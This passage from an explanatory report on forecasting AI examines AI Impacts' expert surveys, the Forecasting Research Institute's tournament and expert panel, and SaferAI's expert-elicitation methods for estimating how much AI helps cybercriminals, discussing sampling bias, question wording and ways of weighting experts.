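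The company's figures partly support him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit the curve from earlier in this section, the 50% time horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 141, doubling every five months. The 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Each month's curve is fitted to only two data points, which is weak evidence, but it is plausible that the agents got much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

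Both sides can therefore find support in the same data. Someone who wants a useful assistant, and can check its work and try again, cares more about the 50% figure. A company that wants to replace its engineers needs something closer to the 80% figure or higher. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed the tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they gave the agents harder tasks, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

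## Surveys and standing panels of experts

Extending a trend works only when someone has measured it for years. Nobody has such data on the chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity, or on when machines will be able to do every job, so researchers ask people who might have informed views. They can run a one-off survey, hold a tournament in which people argue about their forecasts and earn money for accuracy, or recruit a standing panel that answers new questions for years. AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute has run a tournament and a panel.

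### Choosing whom to ask

AI Impacts invites to its surveys everyone who published in six leading AI conferences and journals in a given year and whose email address it can find. In 2023, that was about 20,000 people. This mechanical rule is transparent and stops the organisers from favouring people who agree with them. But it includes doctoral students with a single paper on image compression and may miss engineers who train the most advanced models at secretive companies.

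Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest survey, reports that AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

Leaving these researchers out probably shifts the forecasts toward slower progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic's staff. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models than the public does. But people who expect AI to bring drastic change are also more likely to join an AI company,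 so we can't tell from the gap alone who is right.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical than those at companies that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself.

People who work on reducing AI risk give higher estimates of it than most AI researchers do. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before attending a meeting. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%. AI Impacts' much broader sample put the chance of a similar outcome from AI at 10%, with no deadline. The questions differ, but an organiser who mainly invites colleagues from AI safety should expect high estimates.

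### Getting people to reply

A survey can also mislead if people with certain opinions are less likely to answer it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group tries to prevent this by announcing the survey in advance, sending several reminders and paying each respondent $50, or about $100,000 for 2,000 people. In 2022, 8–9% of recipients replied to early emails, and repeated reminders usually raise the rate to about 17%. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gives people no special reason to take part because they worry about AI or to refuse because they find such worries silly.

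About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey, and about 10% in its latest. These rates are roughly normal for surveys of this size. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it implies a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% in another large survey of AI researchers.

A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, a reader objected that many researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. Grace, who leads the surveys, has some evidence that this did not produce the headline result. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left when they saw questions about catastrophe. Respondents who had given little or no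 thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole group.

In the latest survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share, p, would satisfy 2p/(1 + p) = 0.51, so p would be about 0.34. The median would then fall below 10%, but about a third of researchers would still give at least that figure. For the true share to be only 10%, researchers with that view would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply. A bias that large seems implausible given the vague invitation, but a smaller one could easily have moved the median.

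AI Impacts also looked up demographic details of people who did not reply. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the results slightly milder. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to take part. They expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk, so correcting for this gap would make the results slightly more alarming.

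### Wording the questions and combining the answers

Before sending out a survey, AI Impacts has test respondents complete it while explaining aloud what they think each question means. This reveals questions that respondents understand differently from the writers.

The group then randomly assigns people different versions of the survey. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which lets AI Impacts ask more questions without making the survey longer. Random assignment also shows how much the wording matters, because the groups answering each version should be similar. For example, some respondents estimate how likely an event is within a fixed number of years, while others estimate how many years it will take for the event to reach a given probability. The second group tends to give earlier dates.

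The question about extinction has three versions. The first asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asks only about cases caused by humans' inability to control AI, and the third adds a limit of 100 years. The first version includes everything in the other two, so its answer should be the highest, but in 2023 its median was 5% and the second version's was 10%. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Respondents also tend to pick round numbers, however, so a small difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

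Large surveys collect little of the reasoning behind experts' answers. AI Impacts puts open questions to a random subset of its respondents, but only interviewers can follow up on an answer as it is given. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers could then ask how they thought it would happen. The researchers typically expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would come after that. A sample of 25 is too small to estimate what share of the field agrees, but the interviews can help survey designers decide which questions to ask.

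After a survey, analysts have to combine the answers. Each respondent to a question about dates gives only three points, such as the probability that something will exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's points, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance that a technology will exist by 2042 at 80%, 60% and 10%, the average is 50% and the reported year is 2042. The median is 60%, so using the median would give an earlier year. Choices like this can change a headline date even when the answers stay the same. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with open-source code that lets anyone try other methods on the same answers.

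### Two questions, more than fifty years apart

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents from six venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that most of the questions have stayed nearly identical, which makes changes in the answers easier to interpret.

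Respondents to one version of the survey estimate when high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to another version estimate when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them for it. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

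| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers at AI Impacts did not expect such a large difference and say they don't know the cause. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations think of the jobs that are hardest to hand over, such as judge or priest, while people asked about "every task" think of a list of separate technical problems. Respondents may also have considered whether society would accept a machine in such jobs, although they were told to consider only what is feasible.

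Anyone who quotes 2042 without 2098 is therefore giving only one of two answers from the same survey. People also mix up the definitions when they repeat the figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions the gap of 69 years but defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's earlier polls, and it is much easier to satisfy than AI Impacts' definition, which requires AI to be able to do every task.

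The changes over time are more informative than the dates themselves, because whatever made people answer the two questions so differently probably affected every survey. Both dates moved earlier in both of the later surveys. The biggest shift came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts described it as a drop of one to five decades, depending on the question. The move from 2047 to 2042 is smaller and less certain, because different people replied and the response rate was lower.

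In 2016 the combined forecast for every task was 2061, 45 years away. By 2024 it was 2042, 18 years away, so the experts had brought the date forward by 19 years in only eight years. If they had been making the best use of the evidence all along, they should have been about as likely to push the date back as to bring it forward. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that the earlier forecasts were too slow, though AI progress may simply have been faster than anyone could reasonably have expected.

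The latest answers are also old. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The time horizons METR measured grew many times longer in between, so the survey can't show what researchers think now.

### What the risk figures mean

In the latest survey, the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. About a quarter of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, reports these figures alongside a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. One interviewee put the chance of extinction at about a half. The makers of the series say they chose people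 through their own contacts. Despite its problems, the survey is a better guide to the field as a whole because its respondents were not chosen that way.

The 2023 survey's question covered permanent loss of control as well as extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the survey all shared the theme that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But a respondent might have given 5% while thinking mainly of a future in which people survive but have lost control. AI Impacts accepts that it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some comments suggest the share is low.

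The number format might affect people's answers even more than the definition does. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. Another group saw examples of low probabilities, such as the chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

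AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its survey. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would probably choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave more than 10%, and they are unlikely to have meant something tiny. The group adds that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more accurate. The examples could have pulled answers down, just as a percentage scale could have pulled them up. Still, a difference this large suggests that many people have no stable probability for such an event until someone asks them. So the surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of how large it is.

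A high probability also doesn't show what worries people most. In the same survey, 83% of researchers said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. Portfolio points out that the results are compatible, because someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry about something else most days.

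### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether experts and superforecasters would agree after arguing for months, rather than thinking for a few minutes as they would in a survey. The tournament had 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half specialists, and 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

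The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists. In the third stage, the organisers formed mixed teams so that the two groups had to respond to each other's arguments. Finally, each mixed team read another team's reasoning. Participants could change their forecasts throughout, so the organisers could see which arguments changed their minds.

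The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. For questions about the next few years, they could compare the forecasts with what happened. This doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because participants would have to wait decades for a prize and nobody could collect one if extinction occurred. On such questions, participants also predicted what other participants would say, and the organisers rewarded those who came closest, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gives people a reason to think carefully now, on the assumption that careful people tend to converge on the truth. However, someone who knows something the others don't can earn more by ignoring it and predicting the usual view.

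The two groups still disagreed about AI after exchanging arguments. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Each group had heard the other's case and had been paid to take it seriously, so ignorance of the arguments can't fully explain the disagreement.

### How accurate the participants were

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, so the organisers could check whether either group had been more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal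 standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions that all resolved as yes, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the specialists' is 0.58, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The scores are bad partly because we looked only at outcomes that surprised people, but the pace of AI in those years was still far from what careful forecasters expected.

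It is harder to say how much the table favours the specialists. They gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and a single ratio of about 3 is a more sensible summary than the product of the four ratios, which is about 65. If the outcomes were independent, the product would be the right figure, and a reader who began with equal trust in both groups should now strongly prefer the specialists. A ratio of 3 is some reason to trust the specialists more, but it is far from enough to settle which group is right about extinction.

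The climate technology results are also a reason for caution, because specialists expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields but were only more accurate on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Perhaps the AI specialists understood AI better, or perhaps people who devote their careers to a technology tend to expect a lot from it and the AI specialists were lucky.

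The superforecasters and the specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

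However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the recent trend. Many of the questions were about rare events, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, or slow-moving quantities, and both rules do well on these. But the no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI tests. The lesson for AI forecasters is to start with the trend, as METR and Epoch AI do, and depart from it only for good reasons.

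The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, by about one standard deviation. It may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the trend. Someone who has 20 forecasts should therefore use the median rather than pick the forecaster with the most impressive job title.

### What this says about long-run risk

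The organisers had hoped that the resolved questions would show whose views on extinction to trust. If the most accurate people over three years had also been the most or least worried about 2100, that would have been a reason to give their views more weight. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero.

A modest relationship between accuracy and views on risk could still have gone unnoticed, though a strong one would probably have shown up. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 before researchers can distinguish it from chance. Accuracy on 38 questions, few of them about AI, is also a rough measure of skill, which makes any real correlation look weaker.

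Within the tournament, the better forecasters were no less worried about AI than the rest, so superforecasters' records on elections and wars are not a reason to dismiss the specialists' fears. The specialists' better guesses about language models don't confirm their 3% for extinction either, because a person can be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong about what it will do. The two groups disagree about what rapid improvement would lead to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar point about all expert surveys on the subject. However much experts know about AI, they have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it has never happened.

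The next questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%, so the result will barely separate the groups unless he has, which would count heavily against the superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute staff have also been working on a short test to identify promising forecasters. It could help find people who are good at AI questions without waiting years for their forecasts to resolve.

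### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single survey goes out of date quickly, and a tournament exhausts its participants. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same people. It began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

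When the median changes between two AI Impacts surveys, some of the change may come from differences in who replied. A standing panel avoids this problem by asking the same people again, so a change in their answers means they have changed their minds. A panel can also build up a record of each member's accuracy, because many of its questions resolve soon. However, some panelists drop out, perhaps because they are busier or less interested than those who stay. Answering forecasting questions every few weeks may also lead panelists to think differently from other experts.

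Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. The experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Differences among experts can be larger than differences between groups. The panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward each. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. A median doesn't show this split, so someone planning for the future should prepare for both possibilities rather than act as if the experts agreed on a number in between.

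In spring 2026 the institute asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

The implied chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40% (half of 80%), so the year in which it passes 50% must be later. The order of the two groups is surprising, because the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected slower progress than the specialists. The superforecasters may have learned from their misses, but this panel's experts also differ from the AI specialists of 2022, because they include many economists and policy specialists.

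The same spring, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Two people who read that threshold will imagine roughly the same event, which avoids the ambiguity of AI Impacts' "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

It is too early to judge the panel's accuracy properly, but the first signs resemble those from the tournament. In 2026 the institute said that recent AI test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

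### A dispute over one question

People disagreed about what one number in the panel's first report meant. The institute had described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between them.

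The institute asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The institute did not ask for the probability of each scenario, but the report presented these figures as probabilities, and a summary gave the average expert's estimate as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

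The expected share of a panel that will choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. Suppose a panelist is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. The panelist should answer 30%, even though they are sure that most of the panel will choose "moderate". Another panelist might see a 30% chance of a transformation so dramatic that everybody would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. Their expected share is also 30%, but in this case it is a probability.

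If the panelists reported the share they expected on average, the published average of 23% is therefore consistent with any chance from zero to 46% that a majority would choose "rapid". The chance can't be higher, because a majority means a share above 50%, and a 47% chance of such a share would be enough to put the average above 23%. Even this range assumes that the panelists reported averages. Someone who sees a 51% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 49% chance that nobody will choose it might reasonably have answered 100%, the most likely result.

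A co-author of the report at first defended the choice. The institute wanted to be able to reward good answers, and because no outside source will announce in 2030 which scenario came true, the panel's own verdict can settle the question, much as reciprocal scoring did in the tournament. That is a good reason to ask the question this way, but the answers still aren't probabilities. In December 2025 the institute accepted the criticism and changed the report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

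Critics also objected that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, and respondents who expected less than that had no lower option. Putting it at the bottom of the scale might have led people to treat it as the least progress that could happen. The author replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025.

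Later evidence partly supports both sides. METR's tests in 2026 suggest that AI has probably reached the scenario's standard for software, at least on self-contained tasks, so that part was not too ambitious. But because the scenario combines software and household robots, respondents have to decide which matters more, and their answers don't show what they decided. The institute could have avoided this by asking about each capability separately, as it does in most of the panel's other questions.

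## Structured elicitation of risk estimates

In most surveys and panels, respondents give one number for a whole outcome, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. An analyst judging the danger of a particular AI model needs more specific numbers, such as how much more likely a criminal group is to succeed once it can use the model, and how many more groups will try. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much having an AI system increases a person's chance of succeeding at a task.

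Existing data don't provide these numbers. AI companies test what their models can do, but a model's score on a set of hacking puzzles doesn't show how much money criminals will steal with its help. Records of past harm also help little, because criminals have only recently begun to use capable AI and their victims rarely know whether they did. Experiments with volunteers would be better evidence, but they take months, and developers have usually released newer models by the time the results come out.

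Other industries with this problem use expert estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses them to assess the risks of nuclear power plants. At SaferAI, a French non-profit, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt the approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They want risk estimates that a regulator could compare with a limit. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Enforcing such a limit for AI would require estimating the risk first.

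### Splitting a risk into questions

Few people can give a sensible answer to "How much damage will AI-assisted cybercrime do next year?" SaferAI therefore splits the yearly damage from one type of attack into four factors:

damage per year = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million. The damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 30%, the damage rises to about $29 million, because 1.3⁴ is about 2.86. Small changes in every factor can therefore produce a large change in risk. Errors compound in the same way, so experts who overestimate each factor by 50% will overestimate the damage about fivefold.

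The analysts usually split the chance of success further, into the steps an attacker has to complete. Experts estimate the chance that an attacker completes each step, assuming the attacker has completed the one before, and the analysts multiply the results. Smaller steps are easier to think about, and the separate estimates show which step stops most attackers. But a long list of steps can leave out routes that a real attacker would find, and two experts may picture different routes when they answer. SaferAI keeps splitting until a specialist can estimate each step, but stops earlier if good data already exist for the larger step.

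The next task is to estimate the risk without AI, which gives the experts a baseline. Most of the work is desk research in incident reports and crime statistics, which a specialist then reviews. SaferAI once tested a reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them. He argued that all three were wrong. The test covered only one reviewer, but it is an easy way to check whether experts are reading carefully or just approving what they receive.

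### From Delphi to IDEA

A classic Delphi study repeats rounds of private estimates and anonymous feedback until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the feedback lets one expert's evidence reach the others. However, some people move towards the median simply because it is the median, so the final agreement may not mean the group has become more accurate.

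The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that doesn't aim for agreement. Experts first investigate the question alone, using the same background material, and write down an estimate with reasons. They then see one another's answers and discuss why the answers differ. The discussion is meant to help them find words they have understood differently, share evidence and test arguments. Finally, each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the organiser aggregates the second estimates mathematically.

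For each quantity, an expert answers four questions:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The last question is there because people tend to be overconfident. Most people asked directly for a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth give one that is much too narrow. In IDEA, they choose a range first and then say how confident they are in it.

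The organiser has to convert the ranges to the same level of confidence before comparing them. If L, H and B are the lowest value, highest value and best guess, C is the expert's stated confidence and S is the level the organiser wants, the usual conversion is

new lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper end = B + (H − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess for a probability is 35%, and they are 60% confident in a range of 20% to 60%. Converted to 80% confidence, the range becomes 15% to 68%. This conversion is only a convention, which assumes that the range widens in proportion to confidence. The organiser has to cut off any result below 0% or above 100%.

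Combining best guesses alone can seriously understate a risk. People asked for a best guess tend to give the value they find most likely, which may be far below the average of everything they think possible. Suppose an expert thinks a group will most likely make 2 attempts a year, but could make anywhere from 1 to 30. The formula SaferAI uses for such quantities gives an average of (1 + 4 × 2 + 30)/6 = 6.5, more than three times the best guess.

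SaferAI therefore runs a simulation that picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the damage and repeats this many times. Drawing all the values from the same expert keeps each person's view of the problem intact. If half the panel thinks AI matters a lot and the other half thinks it hardly matters, the simulation produces a wide range of damage estimates, which correctly reflects their disagreement.

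### Weighting experts by how well they do on a test

SaferAI's simulation gives every expert an equal chance of being picked. The mathematician Roger Cooke thought that better judges should count for more, and developed what he called the Classical Model. The experts answer perhaps ten test questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows the answers and they don't. For each question they give three values: one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. They then answer the questions that the organiser cares about in the same format, and the organiser weights them by their test results:

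weight ∝ calibration × informativeness, if calibration is at least α; otherwise zero

The cut-off, α, excludes experts whose calibration is too poor. Some organisers set it in advance, often at 5%, and others choose the value that gives the combined answers to the test questions the best score.

The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as this one. If N is the number of test questions, p the expected share of true answers in each interval and s the observed share, we calculate

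2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

and look up the probability of a result at least this large in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges. On each question it equals Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the whole plausible scale that lies in each interval, and the organiser averages this over the questions.

If two experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100, a confident one might always give values like 40, 50 and 60, while a cautious one might give values like 20, 50 and 80.

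| | Confident expert | Cautious expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| Calibration | 0.002 | 0.83 |
| Informativeness | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Product | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The cautious expert gets 99% of the weight even without a cut-off, although the confident one is five times as informative. This is typical, because calibration scores often differ by a factor of hundreds, while informativeness rarely differs by more than a factor of about five. Informativeness mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

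Analysts have used the model on volcanic eruptions, nuclear accidents and many other hazards, and have argued for years over whether the weights help. Giving more weight to people who did well on the test questions will naturally improve results on those questions, so a fair check has to hold some of them back. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 with data from 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine studies, which could easily be chance. Abigail Colson and Cooke held back larger sets of questions, using data from 33 later studies. Performance weights won in 26, which is very unlikely to be chance.

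In 2021 Cooke and two colleagues reported that weighting also improved single-number predictions. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, combining their full ranges with equal weights improved accuracy by 46%, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the experts' stated uncertainty, which an organiser can collect without any test questions. Cooke co-wrote much of the evidence in favour of performance weights. With these weights, the combined answer may also depend on only one or two people after the cut-off.

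Good test questions about AI are hard to find. They should resemble the study's real questions, and an expert should have to work out the answer rather than remember it. In a study of AI and cybercrime, a question about last year's ransom payments would test knowledge of crime, not AI. Questions about AI test scores have the opposite problem, and many experts will already have seen the scores. The best questions would ask how much AI helped people in real trials, but researchers have run few of those. SaferAI gave its experts short calibration exercises as practice and did not weight their answers.

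### A pilot on AI and cybercrime

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's first attempt to turn an AI test score into a probability of harm. The researchers chose a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large company, and studied only one of the attack's six steps, the creation and use of malware. Professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated that a group without AI would succeed at this step 25% of the time.

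The researchers described the AI's capability using Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five tasks, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked what the group's chance of success would be if each were the hardest task its AI could solve. The answers give a curve relating test performance to the probability of success, which anyone can apply to a new model by finding the hardest task it can solve.

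The organisers invited 20 people who knew both cybersecurity and AI, and 11 accepted. Two then couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered everything. The researchers excluded two people's answers after confirming that they had misunderstood the question. For the harder tasks, the published answers come from only five people.

The two-hour workshop took place online. The organisers split the experts into two groups because people tend to speak up less in groups of more than five, and they put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. For each 15-minute task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. They gave one number each time instead of the four used in IDEA, so the study recorded how much the experts disagreed but not how unsure each of them was.

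Discussion helped clear up some confusion. One expert initially gave 75% for the easiest task, while everyone else gave 35% or less, and lowered it to 30% after the discussion. But the two groups' estimates grew further apart as the tasks got harder. The table shows each group's average revised estimates for the first four tasks.

| Hardest task the AI can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
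|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 58% | 33% |

On the four-hour task, the first estimates in Group A ranged from 40% to 60%, and the revised ones from 55% to 60%. The two experts left in Group B started at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. People in the same group agreed more after talking, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. An organiser who had run only one group would have seen close agreement and might have wrongly taken it as evidence that the estimates were accurate.

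Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that contest puzzles are tidy and self-contained, whereas a real attack involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of an AI. The groups disagreed about what a high Cybench score implies about real attacks, so adding more puzzles to the test would not bring their views closer. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the real activity more directly, for example by running trials in which only some people have AI.

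The researchers put the chance of success at 30–35% for models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% for models that could solve the hardest tasks on Cybench. The direction is plausible, but the exact figures deserve little trust. The experts knew the baseline of 25% and may have adjusted too little from it. They also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that this had pushed them to raise their estimate each time. They had to guess at details the question left out, such as how well the company defended itself, how long the group had, and whether the AI could solve the task reliably or only once.

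SaferAI later fixed some of these problems. Its methodology paper defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten and has experts give all four of IDEA's answers. It also brings in superforecasters to question the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

### Fifty estimates per expert

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a much more ambitious follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine types of attack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. For the rest, SaferAI tried out simulated experts made from a language model.

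For that one model, the experts had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate needed a best guess, a range, a confidence level and a written reason. At ten minutes per estimate, one round would take over eight hours, and the experts had to do two, with an online workshop in between. The whole process took weeks or months. To save time, SaferAI didn't ask about steps where attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI can't improve those much.

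The workload makes recruitment harder. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part (21%), whereas 55% of those invited to the two-hour pilot had accepted. Much of an elicitation researcher's job is therefore finding suitable people, keeping them interested and cutting questions that wouldn't change the result.

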